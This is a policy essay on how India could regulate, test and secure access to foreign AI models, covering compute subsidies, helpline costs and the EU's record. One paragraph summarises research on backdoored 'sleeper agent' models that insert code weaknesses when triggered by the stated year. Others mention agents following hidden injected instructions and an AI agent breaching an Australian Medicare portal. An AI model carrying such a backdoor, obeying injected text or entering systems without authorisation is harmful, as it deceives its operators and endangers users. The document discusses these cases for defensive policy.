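A government that cannot bargain for early access to a model can still set conditions in its own law. It can require documents before a model goes on sale, tests before a ministry buys it, or reports of serious incidents. It can also make developers liable for harm and ban particular uses or abilities. It can enforce these rules against a foreign company only if it can reach the company's money, staff or users.

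### What makes a foreign company comply

Penalties for AI companies vary widely between jurisdictions. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to name a representative in the country for officials to deal with. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2021, India has required large social media platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted if the platform breaks the rules. Parliament could extend this requirement to AI developers, though some might then keep their staff out of the country.

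Submitting documents before sale is the cheapest of these duties to meet, because large American developers already write safety plans and model reports for California. India could ask for the same documents plus test results in Indian languages. The duty fails if nobody with any authority reads them. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the rules on assessing AI risk require anyone to send the result to a named authority. A developer can also choose tests that make its model look good, and a rule that applies only to sales may not cover a free app or an open-weight model that Indians download from abroad.

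A government can require tests before it buys an AI system and enforce the requirement through the contract. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets, and requires verification before release and after a major update. A company that ignores the guideline may lose the contract, even though the guideline is not a law. Such tests protect ministries but not private hospitals or banks. They can also fail when a ministry buys a chatbot from a local reseller that knows little about the foreign model inside it.

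Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, warns that purchasing rules can end up protecting domestic suppliers and leaving the rest of the economy with worse tools. He writes that governments in much of Europe and East Asia already favour domestic models. Schwab and colleagues found no such preference in the rules they studied, perhaps because they searched for safety rules, not industrial policy.

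A rule on incident reports needs an authority to receive them, an event that triggers them, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 reporting rules in the study, 19 state no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence, two of them from the EU and one for Brazilian courts. India deliberately left out the consequence. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without fear of a penalty. A similar scheme in American aviation lets pilots avoid a penalty if they report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days. Pilots benefit because they would otherwise risk a penalty, but a foreign developer that faces none in India gains little from a promise of forgiveness.

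Liability has an advantage over fines when a company has few assets in India. California's law on foreign judgments lets its courts enforce compensation awards from abroad but does not cover fines. A patient who won damages against an AI developer in Chennai could try to collect them in San Francisco. To win, the patient would have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, usually without seeing how it works, and the developer could blame the hospital. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. India's consumer law makes manufacturers liable for defective products but contains no such presumption.

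Bans are easiest to enforce when the government can block the service. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. India's IT ministry gave X, the social network that carries Grok, 72 hours to act. Within days X restricted the editing of photographs of real people, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks. Britain and California were also investigating, so the change cannot be credited to the Asian governments alone. Blocking would not have worked against an open-weight model on someone's own computer. Blocking also depends on somebody noticing the breach, and more than half of the 127 prohibitions in the study do not specify who is responsible for that.

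### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed record of which of these duties exist, but they do not cover liability. Five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills of the European Union and nineteen countries and territories between 8 June and 30 July 2026. The nineteen were France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Chile, Peru and Canada in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. The researchers found 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such models.

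The researchers recorded what each document required in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. This produced 382 provisions. They recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where a complete search of an area found nothing. They used the AI model Claude to help with about four-fifths of these records but checked every entry against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

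Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for just over half of these, and ten jurisdictions have none. Still, most governments cover much the same subjects. According to the paper's abstract, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions are active in at least three of the four areas. The conclusion gives fifteen, and the table of results suggests that the difference is Germany, which qualifies only if EU law counts. Some jurisdictions have done little to count as active. Chile, for example, qualifies because of a single bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

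Rules on evaluation appear stronger than those in any other area, but they have the least legal force. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation, only six of them binding. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, and most name a type of test without defining a failing result. Only two call for assessing how much more harm a user could do with a model than without it.

The paper concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Its detailed results list an exception, Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. But Article 30 only directs companies to try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, which would be hard to enforce, so the conclusion is nearly right.

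The figures are based on the text of the rules, and companies may behave quite differently. Japan has no binding rule in the study, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The researchers also left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete.

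| Country | What the study found | Whom the binding rules reach | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 20 provisions in nine documents, covering all four areas | Online platforms, through one set of rules | Any binding duty on the developer of a model |
| Brazil | Provisions in all four areas, 18 of them binding | Courts, election campaigns and people who commit certain crimes | A general AI law; the bill dates from 2023 |
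| Kenya | A strategy, a code of practice and a bill, covering all four areas | Nobody | Any law in force; the bill would create a commissioner with power to enforce it |
| Nigeria | One bill, covering risk assessment and evaluation | Nobody | Any law in force, and any prohibition or incident reporting even in the bill |

India has five provisions on incident reporting, more than any other country in the study. They apply to public authorities, suppliers, online platforms and organisations that use AI, but not to the company that built the model.

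The bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would place tougher duties on developers than most of the richer countries in the sample do. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors, much as other regulators license financial auditors. Enforcing these duties would be harder than writing them into a bill, however. If Kenya passed its bill and a developer ignored it, the strongest penalty would be to block the developer's service, which would hurt Kenyans more than the developer.

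### India's guidelines and the law that has not arrived

The IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who now sits on the UN's scientific panel, led the drafting committee. The guidelines make recommendations on infrastructure, training, regulation, risk, accountability and institutions. They assign the work to three bodies: a governance group to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise it, and the AI Safety Institute to do research and technical checks.

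The government explicitly favours growth, and one of the guidelines' seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint, according to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). An earlier Press Information Bureau statement (2025) describes a "techno-legal" approach, in which the state pays for tools such as deepfake detectors as well as making rules. LatestLY's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* reports that the action plan includes a risk framework for India, an incident-reporting system and liability rules. Under the guidelines, human approval should also come before an AI system takes a critical action on its own, but none of these measures obliges a foreign developer to do anything.

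The government introduced binding rules in February 2026, when it amended its regulations for online platforms. A platform such as X or Instagram must now remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). A platform that fails in its duties can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. These rules affect foreign companies because the platforms have staff and a large business in India. But the rules apply only after someone has made the content, and they apply to the platform that carries it.

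Officials then began to favour a separate AI law. In April a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, planned to argue for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, said in July that the time for separate legislation had probably come. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month on safety, deepfakes and harm to users (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

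The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports. That is an understandable reason to change a draft, but new models will keep arriving. A law could leave technical thresholds to regulations that the ministry can update.

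### A safety institute without a known budget

India's AI Safety Institute has a small centre that connects universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies, which do much of the work. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, calls this a "hub-and-spoke model". The model lets the institute use experts it could not afford to hire, but these experts have other jobs and may lack clearance to see secret material.

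Nobody outside the government seems to know what the institute spends. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint that the government first planned an institute within the IndiaAI Mission and then said it would be virtual. He could not tell from the budget how much money it received.

The IndiaAI Mission has spent much less than planned. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the year to March 2026, cut this to 8 billion, and budgeted 10 billion for the following year. Actual spending in the year to March 2025 was only 192 million. That spending and the latest budgets for the next two years total about 18 percent of the mission's five-year allocation. If "safe and trusted AI" still gets the 0.2 percent share in the original plan, the current budget of 10 billion provides about 20 million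 rupees for all such work in the country. That is a little over $200,000, less than one experienced researcher can easily earn at a frontier developer.

India's institute cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in eleven jurisdictions, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, but developers give it early access, partly because its testers find faults that the companies want to fix. India's institute probably needs skilled testers more urgently than legal powers, because a power to demand models would be of little use without people who could examine them.

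### A national security report on every imported model

Waslekar and colleagues propose national security impact reports for every AI model, domestic or imported. In the foreword, Pankaj Saran more cautiously applies the idea only to "advanced AI technologies" and says that it "may not be out of place". To make the reports a legal requirement, the paper proposes amending the Digital India Act, but that law is itself still only a proposal.

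No single Indian body is well placed to write the reports. The National Security Council's staff can read intelligence about who might misuse a model, but they do not run an AI testing laboratory. The safety institute can draw on people who know how to test models, but few of them can judge a biological weapon. The developer knows the most but has the strongest reason to play down the danger. It would be sensible for the developer to supply its own test results, the institute to check some of them, and the council's staff to judge what they mean for India.

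The quality of a report would depend mostly on how much access its authors had.

| Access | What an Indian team could find out | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | Which risks the developer says it tested for | The developer chooses what to publish |
| An ordinary paid account | Whether safeguards hold in Hindi or Tamil | The team can start only after release, and the company may suspend its account |
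| Early access with fewer safeguards | What a skilled attacker could do with the model | The developer must agree, and perhaps the US government too |
| Downloaded parameters | Almost everything, including what the model does once someone removes its safeguards | Only possible for open-weight models, and needs a lot of compute |

India could therefore examine an open-weight Chinese model much more thoroughly than a closed American one. An official comparing the two test reports might conclude that the Chinese model was more dangerous, when the testers had only been able to find more of its faults.

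Outside evaluators also have little time to test a model. They say developers typically give them days, not weeks, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. If India wanted its reports finished before a model went on sale, they would be shallow unless India delayed the sale. The IT ministry tried something similar on 1 March 2024, when it told online platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indians. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected.

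Holding back a model can harm national security if Indian banks need it to find weaknesses in their software. A better rule would let most models go on sale while the review continued. For models above a capability threshold, the government could spend two weeks reviewing the developer's documents and then perhaps six running its own tests, and block sales only if it found a serious danger. The tests should cover what foreign evaluators are likely to neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Indian languages and whether it can find weaknesses in software that Indian banks share. The government should also report which foreign government could switch the model off.

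### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies build their models. He accepts that most laws of this kind formally regulate only who can enter a market. But if a company has to change its model to stay in a market too valuable to leave, the law in effect regulates development, and the United States will resist it. A developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help.

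Washington has shown it may give that help. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. Leicht thinks rules of this kind worked better when officials could negotiate them quietly, as they did with European data protection law, and that AI now gets too much political attention for that.

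Leicht also believes that trying to set safety rules for the whole world does harm even when it fails. A government that uses its influence this way has less left for its own needs, such as access to models. Campaigners for AI safety lose the trust of ministers who want to hear about national interests, and American campaigners have to deny that they are importing European rules. Leicht would put the effort into preventing misuse and protecting workers and national income. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

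Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the jurisdictions they studied already do what Leicht recommends, because their rules mostly cover the use of AI. They argue that governments can make these rules work better now, without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to ban. Dubai's financial centre, for example, set conditions on AI systems in 2023 but had nobody to check compliance, so in 2026 it created a system for accrediting independent certifiers.

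India could do the same through the Reserve Bank. If the safety institute tested how well a model resisted fraud in Indian languages, the Reserve Bank could tell banks to consider the result before using the model. The institute would need no new powers, because the Reserve Bank already supervises the banks.

The reply is convincing about users of AI but does not show that a country like India can control a developer. The research covered legal texts, so it cannot show whether OpenAI would obey an Indian order to change a model. Leicht's emphasis on defences is also incomplete. Better security could have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian portal in the Medicare breach, which supports his view. But to be sure of hearing about the attempt, Australia would still have needed the developer to have a duty to report it.

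### The European record

The EU AI Act is the best test of Leicht's argument because it places binding duties on foreign developers. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and restrict or withdraw a model. California's officials have no comparable powers under SB 53, so on paper the EU law offers more than Leicht's comparison of the two suggests.

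OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's detailed code of practice in 2025, before the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Leicht calls the safety and security chapter "a very effective implementation tool", but he predicts that enforcement will fail once a duty becomes really burdensome. The Commission has not had its powers long enough to test this prediction.

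Other parts of the European law support him. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, most of them from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It also removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that had not signed it. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its task and that developers may therefore end up leading the code's implementation.

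European users have received some AI products late. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and introduced a limited version nine months later. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in Europe about five months later than in America. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU nearly three months after its American launch. The licences for several of Meta's open-weight models excluded European users. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply to any of these releases. The delay to Meta's assistant followed a request from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Apple blamed EU competition law. These cases show that regulation can delay AI products, but they do not measure the AI Act's effect.

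Brazil had a similar experience without an AI law. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how to object. Brazil won a real concession but went several weeks without the tools. India could probably win concessions of about that size, but a developer that earned little there would have less reason to restore its service quickly.

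Whether European duties also protect people elsewhere depends on what they require a company to change. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, so the benefits stay there. Iradukunda (2025) points out that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Maintaining a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code will tend to use the same protections worldwide.

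In the Grok case, X applied its restriction on editing photographs of real people to all users, but blocked the creation of some other sexualised images only in countries where they were illegal. Developers can easily vary the filters around a model by country, whereas a change in training usually affects users everywhere. India can therefore expect to benefit from some European safety work without passing a similar law, but it cannot count on filters for harms that its own law does not mention.

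The EU's law has spread less than the protections. No other jurisdiction in the study has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea also uses a compute threshold, but sets it ten times higher and adds two conditions, so a model can face extra duties in the EU but no equivalent ones in South Korea. Chile's government modelled a bill closely on the EU law, and universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the hearings, according to an expert consulted for the study.

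Information for regulators reaches other countries least of all. A developer that signs the European code sends the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models but has no duty to send one to the Indian government. India could ask for a copy whenever a ministry buys one of these models. Since the report is already written, sharing it would take the developer very little extra work, although it might want a promise of confidentiality.

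## Choosing between home-built, open-weight and bought models

No Indian law can keep a foreign model running after its developer or host country withdraws it. To protect its access to AI, the government could pay Indian companies to train models, run open-weight models on computers inside the country, or buy access from several foreign companies so that losing one matters less. Politicians usually call the first two options "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and change without another state's permission. All three options would still leave India partly dependent on other countries.

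| Option | Capability | Who could stop it | What India still imports | Who handles safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained in India | Well below the frontier | Its Indian owner or the Indian government | Chips | The Indian developer |
| Open-weight model on Indian-owned servers | Some months behind the best closed models | The server's owner or the Indian government | Chips and new versions of the model | Whoever runs it |
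| Open-weight model on an American cloud in Mumbai | The same | Also the cloud company and the US government | Chips, cloud services and new versions | Whoever runs it |
| Closed models from several companies | The best on sale in India | Each developer, its cloud supplier and its host country, within hours | Everything | Mostly the developer |

If chip supplies stopped, India's existing chips would keep working but eventually wear out. Such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to Digital India, a government website.

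Buying from several companies protects a ministry only against risks that the companies do not share. Suppose a ministry has two American suppliers and a 6 percent chance each year of losing each one. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be about 0.4 percent. But if 4 of the 6 percentage points come from the risk of an order cutting off all American models, the chance of losing both is about 4 percent. Keeping an open-weight model on an Indian server would then lower the risk of losing every model much more than adding a third American supplier would.

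The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on 3 December in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, how much that matters depends on the work. A helpline that tells farmers when to sow would lose little by using last spring's best model. The lag could matter more to a bank looking for weaknesses in its software, because attackers might be using this month's best model.

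Europe is debating the same choice with far more money. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an EU plan of June 2026 aims for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over a decade, but does not settle who will pay. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models. Wachter doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race.

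### What the IndiaAI Mission has paid for

The IndiaAI Mission supports both domestic options. Private cloud companies buy most of the GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and the Mission subsidises the start-ups, researchers and public bodies that rent them. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees for the Mission over five years. By 9 February 2026 the agency that runs it had received about 4 billion rupees, or 3.9 percent, according to veda.ng, a website that analysed the parliamentary papers.

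The IndiaAI Mission's GPU count has hardly changed in a year. PIB, the government's press office, gave it as 38,000 in late 2025, and Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) put it at 38,231 in March. Digital India still gave a figure of just over 38,000 in November. Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, spoke of 62,000 GPUs in *MeitY's Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026), but he seems to have been counting the whole country. The target for the end of 2026 is 100,000, according to Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026). India will almost certainly miss it, since the bidding round under way in October was for only 10,000.

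The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, and eight are for small language models. Finished work includes a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, has built India's best-known home-built models. It released open-weight models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit. Its compute bill was 2.47 billion rupees (about $26 million) for 4,096 H100 chips over six months, according to press reports cited by veda.ng. Even if Sarvam had used all that chip time to train a single model, at realistic speeds it would have reached only a fifth to a third of the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier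 model.

Krutrim, which the founder of the taxi company Ola set up, has moved from building foundation models to selling cloud computing. It reported revenue of 3 billion rupees for the last financial year. The Next Web judged in June that Krutrim was not close to matching Claude Fable 5.

Companies keep the rights to models they build with the Mission's support. A ministry that relies on an Indian model therefore needs to know what will happen if the company closes or a foreign buyer acquires it. This matters less with Sarvam's models, because the ministry can keep its own copy.

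### Idle chips and unmet demand

Much of the subsidised compute stands idle. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, calls India's domestic capacity "severely underutilized". Rhodium reasons that if chips stand idle even at subsidised rates, Indian demand for AI must be lagging behind construction. The Economic Times, citing a letter from the Mission to its cloud providers, reported that the providers had committed 33,099 chips, the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed.

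The government's approvals also suggest low use. By August it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to run 38,231 chips for about ten days. That total seems to leave out Sarvam, whose six months of GPU time come to about 18 million hours. Including those hours would raise the figure to only about thirty days.

Rhodium's inference about demand is probably only half right. In the same month, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Chips can sit idle despite this demand if the Mission offers the wrong ones on the wrong terms. For example, a start-up that needs 500 connected H100s for three months cannot use a week's lease on a few older chips. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026)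 attributes the underuse to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, adds that leases for some work last only seven days and that many of the chips suit running models better than training large ones.

The subsidy also favours training models, although most applicants want to run them. The Mission pays the whole compute bill for training Indian foundation models but only 40 percent for running models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. A cloud consultant told Singh that more than 60 percent of start-ups asking for access want to run models.

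The government has responded by helping the companies that own the GPUs. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), it will probably encourage them to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. In the latest bidding round, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance and pass it on to users as they apply. This would keep the companies in business, but the government would bear the loss if nobody applied.

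Private data centres are growing much faster than the Mission. Companies committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in a year, by Rhodium's count. India has about 1,575 megawatts of capacity, and the rating agency Crisil projects a fivefold increase by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). One attraction is that Mumbai is cheaper to build in than any of the world's other big data-centre hubs except Shanghai. Supplying power is harder. In the second quarter of 2026, India wasted 11 percent of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it.

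Few of these centres will serve Indians first. The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies does not cover services to Indian customers (Krishnan, *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers*, 2026). Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) found that local demand was weak because companies outside regulated fields such as banking and health mostly keep and process their data abroad. Rhodium expects the states to face pressure to change their own incentives once people see how few jobs the centres bring. It also warns that Chinese developers who are short of chips may remotely rent chips in India, which could give Washington a reason to restrict India's supply.

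### The cost of a farmers' helpline

If the agriculture ministry ran a helpline that answered 1 million questions a day, the cheapest option would be to buy answers from a company that runs a small, efficient model for many customers. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 US cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At that price, and at 95 rupees to the dollar, the helpline would cost about 14 million rupees a year. With a leading closed model, at an assumed price of one cent a question, it would cost about 347 million rupees a year.

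To run an open-weight model, the ministry would rent servers with eight H100 chips each. Business Standard gives the lowest bid under the Mission as around 140 rupees per chip per hour. If one server answers 10 questions a second and the busiest hour brings four times the average load, or about 46 questions a second, the ministry would need five servers and a spare. At that price, the 48 chips would cost 59 million rupees a year, and engineers might cost another 40 million.

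A model trained in India has the same running costs plus the cost of training. The example uses Sarvam's reported compute bill, spread over three years. It leaves out researchers' salaries, data and failed attempts, so the real cost would be higher.

| How the helpline gets its model | Cost per year in millions of rupees |
| --- | --- |
| Buys a cheap model at 0.04 cents a question | 14 |
| Runs an open-weight model on Indian servers | 99 |
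| Runs a model trained in India and shared by 20 such services | 140 |
| Buys a leading closed model at one cent a question | 347 |
| Runs a model trained in India for this service alone | 921 |

Running an open-weight model is therefore cheaper than buying the best model but much more expensive than buying an adequate one. The comparison also depends on volume. The agriculture ministry said in 2025 that its chatbot Kisan e-Mitra answered more than 20,000 questions a day. At that volume, the leading closed model would cost about 7 million rupees a year, while two servers and the engineers to run an open-weight model would cost 60 million. A small service that could tolerate an interruption should buy access to a closed model.

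Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the quality that costs the helpline 347 million rupees this year would cost about 27 million next year, less than running its own servers costs now. Running an open-weight model would also become cheaper, because newer models do the same work on fewer chips. But the engineers' pay would not fall, nor would the rent on chips the government had booked for five years.

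Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues for this reason that the Mission should spend less on compute and more on Indian-language data. He says compute will get cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, but the data will stay scarce. He is right about data, and the head of a research foundation at the Indian Institute of Science made the same point to Singh: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". His claim about compute is less certain, because Epoch AI measures the cost of achieving a given result, not the cost of renting a chip, and rents can rise when chips are scarce, as they were in October.

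The cheapest protection would be to buy a model and keep an open-weight one as a backup. Renting the 48 chips for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable in June, would cost 3.3 million rupees at the on-demand price of 153 rupees per chip per hour that bidders offered in 2025. The ministry would also have to test the backup beforehand, and the plan would fail if every other ministry wanted the same chips at the same time.

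The Mission's idle chips could serve as a national reserve. According to figures in the letter to providers, about 25,700 committed chips were not in use. They could run 535 helplines of this size if they were all as good as H100s, but many are not. If foreign customers take up these chips, as the government now intends, the reserve will disappear. The government could prevent this by including a clause in the five-year contracts that lets it recall a share of the chips in an emergency.

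### Safety when anyone can run the model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair a safeguard for all its customers at once. Whoever runs an open-weight model has to do this work alone, and people who run one to commit crimes will not do it.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anyone has been able to download the model since 4 November.

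Refusing to run a dangerous open-weight model would not make India safer, because attackers can use it anyway. The danger comes from publishing the weights, which India controls only for models it pays for. Sarvam's models add little to the risk while much stronger ones are free to download. If India paid for a frontier model, it would become a host country itself, and its thinly funded safety institute would have to judge whether the weights were safe to publish.

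A ministry that runs a foreign open-weight model also has to consider hidden faults. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers planted this fault themselves rather than finding it in a commercial model, but their result shows why an Indian bank should be careful with code from any model whose training it cannot inspect.

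The American standards agency NIST reported in 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. India's safety institute would not need to rely on NIST, which belongs to a government that competes with China, because it could download the model and repeat the test.

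### The dispute after June 2026

Indian business leaders drew opposite lessons from the order against Anthropic. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and a credit guarantee of 2 trillion rupees for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips. The fund would provide about 24 times the average annual budget approved for the IndiaAI Mission. The Next Web calls this a quadrupling of annual spending, but it compares one year of the fund with all five years of the Mission.

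A fund of that size could pay for a serious attempt to train a frontier model. At 140 rupees an hour, 500 billion rupees would rent about 400,000 H100s for a year. In theory, they could perform more than forty times the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model. But that is over six times as many GPUs as Abhishek Singh counted in the whole country, and the Mission has struggled to spend a far smaller budget. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, argued that talent and access to compute matter more than capital. Pai's fund would help India get some of both, though probably over several years.

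Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wants Indian organisations to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Outlook Business reports that he wrote, "Technology is the ultimate weapon." A foreign government cannot withdraw a model that already runs on Indian servers, and much office work does not need the best model. The Indian government accepted this reasoning in January 2025, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would keep Indians' data out of China.

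Vembu's approach works as long as somebody keeps publishing good models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its parameters, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). If other Chinese companies did the same, Indian users would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall further behind each month.

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services, argue that India can create more value by putting AI to practical use than by competing to build the largest models. Their companies earn money by installing other people's models, so they have an interest in this view. Still, many Indian start-ups already work this way, adapting existing open models. Kanishk Agrawal, the technology chief of the IT company Judge Group India, said that building a large model from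 scratch was impractical for many of them. But if the model behind an application becomes unavailable, the application stops working unless its builder has prepared a replacement.

Nilekani's and Vembu's approaches are easy to combine. A ministry can buy the best model for its application, test an open-weight substitute every few months and reserve the chips to run it. In the helpline example, the testing and reserved chips cost a few million rupees on top of the price of the bought model. Public money for training could go to speech and text in Indian languages, where foreign developers have less reason to invest and a model can be useful without being at the frontier. Private investors may help, as HCLTech was reportedly likely in June to invest $150 million in Sarvam.

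Pai's fund is harder to justify on present evidence. It would make sense if India expected to lose access to all foreign frontier models for a long time and also expected open-weight models to disappear or fall years behind. Neither has happened, and a smaller programme could train the researchers a larger one would need if the outlook changed.

### What the United Arab Emirates adds

The United Arab Emirates has tried to use its money to get around some of these limits. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes a deal the country made with India during the New Delhi summit. G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras. Its planned capacity is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations a second. The Indian government's new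 system in Delhi will have about 1.1 exaflops, though the two figures may not be measured the same way.

The Emirates are providing the money, American companies are providing the chips, and India is setting the rules, including a requirement to keep the data in India. Joshi concludes from both countries' experience that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most states. She sees sovereignty as a matter of degree, since a country can control its data and models while importing its chips. She recommends "managed interdependence" over relying on the United States or China alone.

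India cannot match the Emirates' spending, because the Emirates have far more money per citizen and far fewer citizens to serve. It can still combine suppliers as they do, as long as it checks what each one could withhold. Indian rules will determine where the supercomputer's data stays, but they will not oblige the US government to license replacement chips, or G42 to pay for an upgrade, when the first chips wear out.

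## Choosing international partners

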